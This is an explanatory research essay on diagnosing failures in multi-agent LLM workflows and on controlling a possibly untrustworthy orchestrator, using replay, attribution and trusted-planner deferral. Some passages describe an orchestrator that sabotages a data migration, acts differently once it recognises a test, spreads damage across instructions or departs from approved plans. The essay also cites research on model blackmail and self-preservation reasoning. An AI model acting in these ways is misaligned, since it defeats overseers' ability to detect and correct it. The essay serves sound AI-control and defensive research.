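Suppose the trial run in the database job fails at minute 100 because customers' second addresses are missing. The orchestrator may have told B's agent to allow only one address. But B's agent may instead have misread a correct instruction, or C's agent may have written a script that drops the extra addresses.

The overseer can test the first explanation with counterfactual replay:

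1. Restore everything to its state at minute 10, just before B's agent received its instruction.
2. Redraw or rewrite the instruction.
3. Let the agents do B and everything after it again.
4. Repeat this several times, and do as many re-runs with the original instruction.

If the trial run fails in nine of ten re-runs with the original instruction but only one of ten with the new one, the original instruction very probably caused the failure. Seven failures against four would be weak evidence, because chance alone produces a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. Comparing drafts before dispatch can reveal a planner's habits, but a replay is needed to find out how those habits affect the job.

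### Reading the log

Reading the log takes much less compute than running the job again. Researchers often test ways of diagnosing failures from logs on Who&When, a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns each log into a graph of subtasks, agents and steps and traces errors back through it. The method attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps giving the same order despite repeated errors, and to the executing agent if the planner tries valid alternatives and the agent still fails. It identified the right agent in about 77% of cases, but the right step in only 29.3% of runs by hand-built systems and 52.0% of runs by automatically generated ones.

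This is difficult partly because people disagree about the right answer. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the orchestrator had replanned during the run, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. In the other five, the blame was hard to divide. In one run, for example, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

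A better reader of the transcript would still have evidence from only one run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based on a transcript can't establish whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier study that found verification failures in many successful runs too. The log of the database job would show the one-address instruction and the missing addresses, but not whether B's agent would have designed the same schema without that instruction.

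### Redrawing a step and everything after it

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a program for such tests. At each step k, the agent sees a state s_k, draws an action a_k from its distribution π(a | s_k) and gets a result o_k from a tool. A function scores the outcome at the end. The program can intervene at a step in five ways:

- redraw the action from the same model
- force a particular action
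- replace the tool's result
- edit the history the agent sees
- switch to another model from that step on

The agent continues from there. Because its later choices are partly random, the program repeats each intervention many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

Redrawing a step measures how much the outcome depended on that particular draw, but other things change too. Suppose the orchestrator limits customers to one address in 20% of its draws, and the job fails in exactly those cases. This table shows what the overseer would find after a failed run.

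| Instruction redrawn, with everything after it | Share of re-runs that fail |
|---|---|
| A. List the tables | 20% |
| B. Design the schema | 20% |
| C. Write the migration script | 100% |

A's instruction seems to matter as much as B's only because resampling A means resampling B as well. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero, which here is B. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, because resampling any later step no longer turns the failed run into a success.

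The same problem makes an early plan-level decision harder to judge than a late action. If the overseer changes G, only G and H run again, but if the overseer changes B, the agents redo seven subtasks, any of which could go better or worse than before. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much keeping the earlier part of a run helps to reproduce a failure. They recorded 536 failures of three multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One, and restarted each run from the step that people had marked as the point of failure. This reproduced the failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for running the whole task again. The advantage was 9.8 percentage points when the replay kept two or three recorded steps and 25.7 points when it kept at least nine.

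The point of commitment isn't always where the fault began. If F's agent sometimes notices the missing addresses and fixes the schema, redrawing F also changes the outcome, so an overseer following the rule would pick F. The rule also misses any fault that the orchestrator repeats in every draw. If every draw limits customers to one address, redrawing B never helps, so the failure seems to have nothing to do with B's instruction. The overseer then has to rewrite the instruction instead of redrawing it.

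Some failures require two bad decisions. Suppose the job fails only if the orchestrator limits B to one address and also omits customers with two addresses from its instructions for the tests (E). Each mistake occurs in 30% of draws. Redrawing B and everything after it lowers the failure rate from 100% to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and redrawing only E lowers it to 30%. These effects of 91 and 70 percentage points add up to 161, although there are only 91 points to explain.

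Shah uses Shapley values to avoid this double counting. The program holds some decisions fixed, redraws the others and measures how much each fixed decision adds to the failure rate. It then averages that increase over every order in which the decisions could be fixed. Fixing B first raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, and fixing it second raises the rate from 30% to 100%, so B's share is (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455. E's share is the same, and the two add up to 0.91, the full rise from 9% to 100%. In an artificial test with the same total effect, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one.

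These tests show that the calculation works when the true cause is known. But Shah validated it only on small artificial models, and the demonstrations used simulated tools, so how well it works on a real orchestrator is still unknown.

### Separating a repair from a lucky re-run

A successful re-run after a change doesn't prove that the change fixed anything. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, including a temperature of 0. In 39 cases, at least one repeat failed. Failed runs also succeeded when repeated unchanged, though less often, with 6.9% of the 536 failures succeeding within three re-runs.

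Some of those recoveries were not real repairs. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the web pages it opened didn't yield the weather records. In a re-run, the system also lacked the records but guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for luck by also replaying the agent's original action from the same point. They restored a simulated online shop to its exact state before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue five times. They then compared the success rate of these continuations with that of five that started with the original action, subtracting the second from the first. The control matters because replaying the original action at a random step of a failed run led to success 27.7% of the time.

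In one case, an agent had refunded a customer for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Nine of 13 models proposed a better email at step 43. With each of these emails, four or five of five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, which made things worse: none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund. The control, which keeps the original action, has to start at the same step as the change, because the chance of recovery can differ greatly even between neighbouring steps.

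Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 did best, proposing changes that led to success 55.8% of the time, 51.3 percentage points above the control. GPT-6 Astra was best at picking the step that other models also blamed but ranked eighth at repairing the runs, so agreement about where a run went wrong is a poor substitute for testing a change.

Without a control, a re-run that succeeds by chance can easily make a harmless step look responsible for the failure. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) count a step as responsible if any of three replacements turns failure into success. If an orchestrator's agents recover by luck in 10% of re-runs, this rule would wrongly count a harmless step as responsible about 27% of the time (1 - 0.9³). The method found repairs for 42.7% of failed runs, but in three of its four benchmarks a model predicted the outcome instead of running the remaining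 steps.

### Editing an orchestrator's plan

Canale and Soulis changed single actions by single agents. The most direct evidence about plans comes from Ma and colleagues, whose system edits an orchestrator's decisions. It splits a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, and uses a model to guess what went wrong in each. The model then rewrites either the plan or an instruction to another agent. The system restores the run to the point of the edit and continues it from there three times.

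They tested this on two agent systems. Magentic-One attempted web tasks from AssistantBench and general questions from GAIA, while a team of agents built with the AG2 framework attempted school maths problems from GSMPlus. GPT-4o powered the agents and proposed the edits. A guess counted as supported if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if at least two carried out the edit but made little or no progress.

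| Tasks | Edited attempts | Runs that succeeded | Guess supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Two methods that criticised and revised the final answer rescued none of the 26 failed runs on the GAIA tasks of mixed difficulty. Intervening where the error arose was more useful than trying to correct the final answer.

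Ma and colleagues compared the edited runs with the original failure, not with new runs of the unedited plan, so some of the successes may be luck. When Luan and colleagues re-ran Magentic-One's failures up to three times without changes, 8.8% succeeded. Lucky recoveries are therefore common enough to matter, but the 8.8% can't be subtracted from Ma and colleagues' figure because Luan and colleagues used a different model and partly different tasks.

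It is also hard to tell whether a plan was at fault because a better plan can fail if the agents can't carry it out. In one inconclusive case, the edited instruction told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, where the necessary link was, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time and never got there. After Ma and colleagues gave the agent a way to scroll to the bottom and improved its handling of PDFs, edits to the orchestrator's messages solved three previously inconclusive cases.

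A successful edit to the plan doesn't show that the agents were blameless either. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the document or correcting the refund would fix the run. In the database job, a more careful agent might have questioned the one-address instruction after seeing the old tables, so either rewriting the instruction or replacing the agent could prevent the failure.

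### Restoring the past state

All of these methods depend on returning to an earlier moment in a run, which is difficult. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to reproduce all 71 failed runs in an archive from AppWorld, a set of simulated phone, email, payment and other apps. They executed the recorded code again without a model, so any difference from the original run came from the environment.

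When re-run with the recorded settings, 42 of the 71 runs (59.2%) gave the same printed output, database changes and test result. Also resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68 runs (95.8%). Long runs were the hardest to reproduce. Of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions, 4 matched with the recorded settings alone and 21 matched when the generator was also reset.

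In 25 of the 29 runs that failed to match at first, the first difference was only in the text about when a login expired. If we ignore differences in printed text, the two methods restored 66 and 70 runs. But a live agent could react to the changed text when deciding what to do next, so the stricter count, which includes printed text, matters for replays with a live agent.

Two restorations of the same run can match on every check and still differ in ways that show up later. Liu and Lu made two such restorations and sent both the same password-reset request. Both gave the same response but stored different reset codes, because their random number generators were at different positions.

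Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in a simulation whose tools sometimes failed at random. At failure rates of 5% and 20%, copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 and 20 of 24 cases, respectively. The snapshot had left out the position in the random number sequence, and saving that position removed every difference. The final result was always the same, so checking only final results would have missed the problem.

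They recommend measuring how often a restored run matches the original before drawing conclusions from it, and note that neither Ma and colleagues nor Shah reports such a figure. Two instructions can still be compared after an inaccurate restoration, as long as both start from the same copy. But the result then applies to a slightly different situation from the one in which the job failed.

To re-run the database job, the overseer would need the files, the messages between agents and the customer records as they stood at minute 10. Customers keep changing their records, so the minute-10 state exists only if someone saved it. The overseer would also need to do the re-runs in an isolated copy, since switching live traffic or deleting the old database again would do real damage.

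### Redrawing an idea until it stays away

An orchestrator that plans in stages may drop a bad idea in one round and bring it back in the next. If the overseer redraws the plan at minute 10 and the early deletion disappears, the deletion could still return when the orchestrator plans the final steps, and a single redraw would then understate how much it matters.

Macar and colleagues, who compared the influence of different kinds of reasoning in blackmail scenarios, faced the same problem in written reasoning. When they removed a sentence and let the model continue, it often expressed the same idea later. Their measure, resilience, counts how many redraws an idea survives. The program redraws the text from the chosen sentence and looks for the most similar sentence in the new version. If the similarity is above a threshold, it redraws again from that sentence. It stops when the idea no longer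 returns or after a maximum number of rounds.

They then measured an idea's influence using only the continuations in which it never came back. This showed that planning sentences had more influence than sentences about self-preservation, whereas with a single redraw, all kinds of sentences had seemed about equally important. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared within one to four redraws.

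The same approach could work for a recurring part of a plan. The overseer would find the decision that schedules the early deletion, redraw it and let the job continue in an isolated copy. If the deletion reappeared in a later planning round, the overseer would redraw that round too, and count the redraws until the deletion no longer appeared. If each redraw has a 90% chance of including the deletion, removing it takes ten redraws on average, compared with two if the chance is 50%. The overseer could then compare outcomes with and without the deletion.

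That comparison needs care because the runs in which the deletion never returns may also differ in other ways. For example, an orchestrator might drop the early deletion only when the agents report problems with the trial run, and such runs could be more likely to fail for other reasons. Macar and colleagues studied the reasoning of single models, so the method is untested on orchestrators.

Another of their results suggests how to edit a plan. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, but sentences sampled from the model itself at the same point sometimes eliminated it. The models often ignored text that didn't fit their own line of thought. The orchestrator may likewise work around a correction that an overseer writes into its plan. Resampling the plan until a version leaves out the early deletion would be a fairer test, if the orchestrator ever writes such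 a version.

Sometimes no single step causes the failure. Macar and colleagues gave a model a hint towards a wrong answer, then copied growing portions of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, usually with no sudden jump. A misleading note about the server lease could similarly have a slight influence on many of the orchestrator's decisions, so redrawing them one at a time might show no clear effect.

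### Cause and intent

A well-controlled replay can show that the plan caused the failure, meaning the same agents would probably have succeeded at the same job under a different plan. It can't show whether the orchestrator intended the failure, because B's agent receives the same words whether the orchestrator made a mistake or wanted to lose the data.

Switching to a trusted planner at B doesn't settle the matter either. If the failures stop, the trusted planner may simply have known more about customer addresses.

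An orchestrator with bad aims could also make replay misleading. If it recognises the re-run as a test, it may write a sound instruction, and the original failure will look like bad luck. Keeping the original instruction for the control runs avoids part of this problem, although the orchestrator still makes any later decisions itself. The orchestrator could also spread the damage over several instructions so that correcting any one of them doesn't prevent the failure. Replacing the whole plan would show that the plan was at fault, but not which part.

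### The cost of re-running from the plan

Ten re-runs from B take 10 × 155 = 1,550 agent-minutes, and ten control runs with the original instruction bring the total to 3,100. If writing a plan takes three minutes, resampling only the plan ten times takes 30 agent-minutes. Each re-run lasts 105 minutes from start to finish, but the re-runs can happen in parallel if there are enough copies of the database.

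Testing a later step takes much less work. Ten re-runs from F take 450 agent-minutes, and ten from G take 150. An overseer who doesn't suspect any particular subtask could redraw each of the eight ten times, re-running only that subtask's footprint each time. That would take 5,800 agent-minutes, about 35 times as much work as the original job.

The overseer can shorten each re-run by stopping it once the fault would have appeared. The trial run reveals missing addresses, so the re-run doesn't need to switch traffic or delete anything. It can also skip the reports, because the trial run doesn't use them. Only B, C, E and F have to run again, which takes 110 agent-minutes per run, or 2,200 for ten re-runs and ten controls.

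The overseer can also estimate how often the orchestrator's plans fail without running every plan. Suppose eight of ten redrawn plans limit customers to one address, and replays show that the job fails 90% of the time with this limit and 10% without it. If the plans are otherwise similar, the orchestrator's plans would fail about 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time. Replays take more compute than redraws, but they are needed only to measure how much the fault affects the failure rate, since the redraws already show how often it occurs.

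## What is lost when a trusted but weaker planner takes over?

If redraws or replays suggest that the orchestrator's plans are the problem, the overseer can let a trusted planner make some or all of the decisions instead. This gives an orchestrator with bad aims less control over the job, but a weaker planner makes more unintentional mistakes.

### Four degrees of deferral

The overseer can choose how much of the planning to hand over. In the table, a branch is a connected part of the dependency graph, such as the switch (G) and the deletion (H) in the database job.

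| What the trusted planner does | What the job keeps of the orchestrator's ability | Where the job still relies on the orchestrator's honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole plan | None of its planning | Nowhere in the plan |
| Rewrites one branch | Its planning of everything else | In every subtask outside the branch |
| Chooses among the orchestrator's candidates | Most of it, if the choice is good | In at least one of the candidates |
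| Approves or rejects the orchestrator's plan | All of it, unless the trusted planner rejects sound plans | In everything the trusted planner fails to notice |

Suppose the orchestrator of the database job is trying to cause the records to be lost. If the trusted planner writes the whole plan, the orchestrator can't choose when the deletion happens. But the trusted planner may overlook customers with two addresses, which a more capable planner would have considered. If the trusted planner rewrites only G and H, it can postpone the deletion, but the orchestrator can still instruct B's agent to allow one address per customer.

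Choosing among four drafts doesn't help if all four contain the same trap. If the trusted planner only approves or rejects plans, the orchestrator needs just one trap that the weaker planner won't recognise. This setup also needs a fallback for writing another plan after a rejection.

### Weak planners and weak executors

When the trusted planner writes the whole plan, the loss in usefulness depends on how much planning matters compared with execution. Researchers test this by using one model as the planner, which writes the steps, and another as the executor, which carries them out.

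*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 planner-executor pairs from four model families on 84 tasks in simulated banking, travel, workplace chat and office software, five times each. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the system completed 30% to 34% of the tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash as executor, it completed 49%.

That comparison changes both models at once. A fairer one starts with the same model in both roles and replaces it with a weaker model in one role at a time.

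| Model in both roles | Usefulness | Weaker model | With the weaker model as executor | With the weaker model as planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.8% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.2% | GPT-5 nano | 71.8% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.0% | DeepSeek V3 | 75.0% | 78.1% |

A weaker planner doesn't always lower scores much. In the Gemini and GPT families, a weak planner did more damage than a weak executor, but for DeepSeek it hardly mattered which role the weak model had. The five Claude pairs all scored between 77% and 85%, and the best pair used Sonnet 4 in both roles, ahead of the pair in which the larger Opus 4.1 planned.

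Stronger executors didn't make up for weak planners. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, switching the executor from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash raised usefulness only from 29.6% to 33.8%. With GPT-5 nano as planner, the stronger executor did worse. However, Dong and colleagues never paired their weakest planners with their strongest executors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. All of these models are more than a year old.

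The test may exaggerate the planner's importance because the planner had to name a tool and its settings for each step, and the executor had instructions to follow the steps exactly. An agent in the database job has more room to notice and question a bad instruction.

A trusted planner that takes over partway through a job also needs to know what has happened so far. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues removed both models' records of earlier steps, and usefulness fell by 8 to 40 percentage points. Giving only the planner its record back recovered most or all of the loss. For the database job, that record should come from a log of the agents' actions, since a suspect orchestrator's summary could mislead its replacement.

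### When the executor matters more

Planning mattered much less in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, a May 2026 study of web agents. The study used 158 tasks that agents without a separate plan had failed in all 25 attempts. It tested three models in every combination of planner and executor, with four plan formats and five runs per task. The table shows averages over the four formats, calculated from the published results.

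| Executor | Planner | Tasks solved at least once in five runs | Success per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 2.5-VL | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen 2.5-VL | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Qwen 2.5-VL | 3.7% | 2.7% |
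| Qwen 2.5-VL | GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 1.6% |

Mixed pairs usually solved more tasks at least once, and the study concludes that different models suit different roles. But their advantage mostly disappears in the success rate per run, which matters more to someone who runs a job once. Switching the planner changed that rate by about one point at most, while using Gemini as the executor roughly doubled it.

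The planner may have mattered so little because it was given only the goal and a screenshot of the first page and couldn't change the plan later. Success rates of 2% to 4% also leave little room for differences between planners.

A newer test suggests that the loss depends on the kind of work. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) upgraded each role from a weaker to a stronger model in five domains and used Shapley values to divide the gain between the roles. The role that mattered more varied by domain. On medical-records tasks that mainly required choosing the right database request, the planner accounted for 29.0 points of the gain and the executor for 3.0.

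One of the main differences between strong and weak planners seems to be how well they arrange for agents to pass on information. *OrchBench* compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini on jobs with 100 subtasks. Both spread the work over about 63 agents, but Doubao's plans omitted an average of 22.7 necessary transfers of information, compared with 0.07 for Gemini's. A program could find many of these omissions by comparing the planned transfers with the dependency graph, so an overseer might recover part of the loss without a better planner.

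A weak planner may also do better with a simpler system. When *The Harness Effect* (2026) moved six models to a more structured orchestration layer, quality fell in 7 of 48 comparisons, and all 7 involved the three smaller models.

The trusted planner also has to suit the agents that will use its plans. In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), plans from strong models helped weaker ones write GPU code, and the gains were larger when both models came from the same family. Switching to a trusted planner from a different developer than the agents might therefore reduce performance a little more than the planner's general ability suggests.

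### The loss from deferring some of the tasks

An overseer doesn't have to defer every task. Suppose the orchestrator's plans succeed on 85% of tasks and the trusted planner's on 55%. If the overseer defers a share q of the tasks at random, the expected usefulness in percent is

85(1 - q) + 55q = 85 - 30q.

This gives 82% if the overseer defers a tenth of the tasks and 70% if the overseer defers half.

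In practice, the overseer will defer the tasks with doubtful plans, and many of those will be hard. If the orchestrator would succeed on a share a of the deferred tasks and the trusted planner on a share t, deferral changes usefulness by q(t - a), so the loss depends on the gap between the planners on those particular tasks. The next table shows two orchestrators with the same average but different gaps.

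| Planner | Easy tasks (80% of all tasks) | Hard tasks (20%) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted planner | 65% | 15% | 55% |
| Orchestrator that handles hard tasks well | 90% | 65% | 85% |
| Orchestrator that struggles with hard tasks | 100% | 25% | 85% |

If the overseer defers a tenth of all tasks, all of them hard, usefulness falls to 80% with the orchestrator that handles hard tasks well, but only to 84% with the one that struggles with them. Random deferral would give 82% in both cases. Deferring hard tasks therefore loses more usefulness than random deferral when those tasks need the stronger model, and less when neither planner can do them.

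Deferral can even raise usefulness if the overseer can tell which plans are unsound, because the original planner would have failed on nearly all the deferred tasks. Current alarms are much less accurate than that. Only 24% of the tasks that Mehta's best alarm flagged for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were failures, so deferring them would have helped only if the replacement succeeded on more than 76% of them.

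These calculations treat all failures alike, but the reason for deferring is often that sabotage would do more damage than an ordinary failure. Suppose the orchestrator would sabotage 1% of its tasks, and each sabotaged task does as much damage as n successful tasks are worth. Deferring a random task then gives up 0.3 successful tasks on average and avoids damage worth 0.01n, so it is worthwhile if n is above 30. Permanently losing a company's customer records could easily do that much damage, but a bad answer to a research question probably wouldn't.

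### Rewriting one branch

Deferring a single branch may limit the loss, but the new branch has to fit the rest of the plan. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model makes such changes. They damaged sound plans in known ways and told the model how to undo the damage. They also ran the corrected plans for 50 school maths problems, and the table shows how often these gave the right answer.

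| Correction | Model rewrites the whole plan | Model rewrites a branch and sees only that branch | Model rewrites a branch and sees the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a subtask | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Change an instruction | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Change the agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Merge consecutive subtasks | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Merge parallel subtasks | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
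| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

Rewriting a branch worked about as well as rewriting the whole plan when the model only had to change an instruction. It worked much worse when the model had to add a subtask or merge parallel ones, since those changes affect how the branch connects to the rest of the plan. Letting the model change the branch's inputs and outputs made the results even worse.

An overseer can therefore probably let a trusted planner reword only the instructions for the deletion. If the plan lacks a subtask that compares the copied records with the originals, it is safer to let the trusted planner rewrite the whole plan. A full rewrite can still keep most of the original. When the model in this experiment rewrote a whole plan, it left at least 97% of the subtasks outside the damaged part unchanged on average.

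The experiment favours branch rewriting in one respect, because the model was told exactly what to fix. A trusted planner that takes over from a suspect orchestrator has to find the faults first, including any outside the branch.

### Choosing and approving

Letting the trusted planner choose among the orchestrator's drafts keeps more of the stronger model's ability, but some is still lost when it chooses badly. *OrchestraBench* cites an experiment on hard science questions in which at least one agent had the right answer 95.5% of the time, but the system's final answer was right only 87.4% of the time.

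Judging plans may be harder still. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemma 4 rate plans for simulated household tasks from 0 to 3. The correlation between a plan's rating and its success was never above 0.18. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, plans that the agent revised after each step averaged a rating of 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time. Trying several plans and keeping the best result succeeded 91% of the time, although those plans averaged only 2.53.

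This may be partly because most ratings were close to the maximum, so they barely distinguished good plans from bad ones. The result still suggests that a trusted model shouldn't choose plans by their general quality. It may be more useful for finding specific dangers in plans that may otherwise look good, such as a deletion that doesn't wait for the trial run.

Approval loses little usefulness if the reviewer rarely rejects sound plans. Suppose the reviewer rejects 10% of sound plans and half of the unsound ones, and the trusted planner writes a replacement for each rejected plan. If the orchestrator's plans are sound 85% of the time, the reviewer rejects 8.5% + 7.5% = 16% of them. If 55% of the replacements succeed, overall usefulness is

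76.5% + 0.16 × 55% = 85.3%,

about the same as without any review. If the rejected tasks are harder and only 40% of the replacements succeed, usefulness falls to 82.9%. But this reviewer also misses half of the unsound plans, and a planner with bad aims would try to write the kind it misses.

### Whether the agents follow the trusted plan

A plan from a trusted planner is only useful if the agents follow it. Oota and colleagues had three models declare a plan and then act step by step with the plan in their instructions. In household, web-browsing and software tasks, the models carried out all the declared steps in order in typically 22% to 45% of runs, though Gemma 4 did so in 12% of its software runs. On a second set of web tasks, the rates were 42% to 68%.

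The models followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, but to plans of six or seven steps in only 5% to 21%. These rates are approximate because it is often unclear whether an action completes a step, and two people who checked a sample often disagreed.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash, success on the household tasks was 48% when the model only had the plan in its instructions, and 84% when the system split the task into subgoals and had a program assign them to separate workers in the planned order. On software tasks, the same change raised success from 36% to 44%.

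These models were executing their own plans, and a suspect orchestrator has more reason to depart from another planner's. If the trusted planner writes the plan for the database job but the orchestrator still sends out the subtasks, the orchestrator could skip the trial run. It would be safer to have a program start each subtask once its prerequisites are complete. Approving a plan also does little good if the orchestrator can depart from it afterwards.

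### Formal planners

The trusted planner can also be a conventional planning program, which finds a plan from a formal description of the possible actions. Another program can then check the plan. Such programs have no aims of their own, and they can be very capable on problems with clear rules. On disrupted travel plans, for instance, the repair program without a language model did nearly as well as full replanning.

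The main difficulty is writing the description of the planning problem. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate a request into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A planning program then looks for a plan. If no plan passes the check, a small model with 8 billion parameters chooses which of 21 repair routines to try next.

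This small model did better than GPT-5 mini and nearly as well as Gemini 3 Flash, both much larger models. On PlanBench, a set of logistics and block-stacking problems, the system produced a valid plan 94.9% of the time when the small model chose the repairs, compared with 91.6% for GPT-5 mini and 97.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. On scheduling and travel problems, the figures were 88.8% for the small model, 51.5% for GPT-5 mini and 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a formal planner does most of the planning, putting a weaker model in charge may therefore lower the success rate only slightly.

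However, most of the repair routines also use a language model, so the small model didn't achieve these results alone. The success rates also count any plan that is valid under the system's own description of the task, which may not match the request. If the description of the database job omits the rule that the old copy must remain until the switch, the planner can schedule the deletion before the switch and the checker will accept it. So a suspect model can still influence the plan if it writes the description.

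Formal planners have other limits. If the planning program runs out of time, Mangannavar and colleagues can't tell whether the problem has no solution or just needs a longer search. Their system also doesn't cover problems with changing numerical quantities. In the database job, a formal planner could find a safe order for the trial run, the switch and the deletion, but its plan would account for customers needing two addresses only if someone included that requirement in its input.

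### Fixed repair operators

The overseer can limit the changes the planner can make instead of replacing it. Kaer, a system by Mallick and colleagues, lets the planner change a plan in only seven ways. The planner can rerun a subtask, give it a new instruction, change its permissions or assign it to another agent. It can also add a subtask, remove one or change a dependency. A program then checks that the new plan follows the rules on which agents may use which tools and receive which results.

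Mallick and colleagues measured how much these limits reduce usefulness when every agent is harmless. They used 14 tasks that require replanning and ran each five times. The table also includes a version of Kaer in which agents can explain failures in their own words instead of choosing from a fixed list.

| Model | Kaer | Kaer with free-text explanations | Magentic-One (no restrictions) |
|---|---|---|---|
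| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.3% | 74.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.7% | 60.0% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.4% | 51.4% | 84.3% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer's task completion rate was 27 percentage points lower than Magentic-One's. Allowing free-text explanations recovered 10 of those points with Sol but made the results slightly worse with Terra. Because the results were mixed and there were so few tasks, the effect of allowing explanations is uncertain.

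The loss depended heavily on what had gone wrong. When an agent or tool was unreliable, Kaer with GPT-5.6 Sol completed 92% of runs, compared with 96% for Magentic-One. When the location or format of the data was unknown at the start, Kaer completed 55%, compared with 100% for Magentic-One. For example, an agent could report that it hadn't found a revenue figure, but it couldn't use the fixed list to tell the planner which web page might have it.

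Kaer also gained less from a better planner. Replacing Terra with Sol raised Magentic-One's usefulness by almost 13 points, while Kaer's stayed at about 65%. Kaer's limits kept the stronger model from using information that would have helped it, and future models may lose even more this way.

The limits also leave the planner free to write bad instructions. Kaer could stop a suspect planner from giving the schema agent permission to delete the old copy, but the planner could still tell that agent to allow only one address per customer.

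### Human planners

A person can notice things that no program has a rule for, such as a promise to customers, but may not check carefully for long. In studies by He and colleagues lasting from 70 minutes to almost three hours, 13 people at an industry research lab were asked to correct faulty plans for multi-agent systems. Ten of them preferred to inspect a plan thoroughly before running it, but as participants tired, they increasingly accepted plausible results without checking them. If a person reviews only part of the database plan, it makes sense to start with the deletion, while they are still alert.

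## How much delay do these checks add to a long workflow?

A 15-minute review can delay the database job by 15 minutes or not at all, depending on which subtasks have to wait for it. The total computing and reviewers' time the job uses is easier to predict, because every call and review adds to it, no matter when it happens in the job.

### Cost and delay

The database job takes 165 agent-minutes of work, but when it finishes depends only on its critical path of 115 minutes.

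Dropping the report updates (D) would save 30 agent-minutes, but the job wouldn't finish any sooner. Speeding up the migration script (C) from 40 minutes to 10 would also save 30 agent-minutes, but the job would finish only 20 minutes sooner, because the path through the tests (E) would then be the longest.

Likewise, a check delays the job only if it takes longer than the spare time at that step. Suppose a person reviews each result for 15 minutes before any other agent may use it. Reviewing A, B, C, F or G delays the finish by 15 minutes each time, but reviewing D or E doesn't delay it, because the reports have 40 minutes to spare and the tests have 20. All seven reviews take 105 minutes of the reviewer's time and delay the job by 75 minutes.

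### Shortening the critical path

*LAMaS* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) trained an orchestrator to shorten the critical path. For each question, the orchestrator chooses a graph of agents that propose answers, and a final stage picks one answer. During training, each agent's penalty for delay depends on the length of the longest path through it, divided by the length of the critical path. In the database job, C would get the full penalty, E 83% of it and D 65%. To protect accuracy, training gives correct answers more weight whenever accuracy falls below a floor. When the system runs, a small controller can also stop further agents from starting, for example when the early answers agree.

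The table shows the average time per question and accuracy with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. The benchmarks cover school maths (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), competition maths (MATH) and professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

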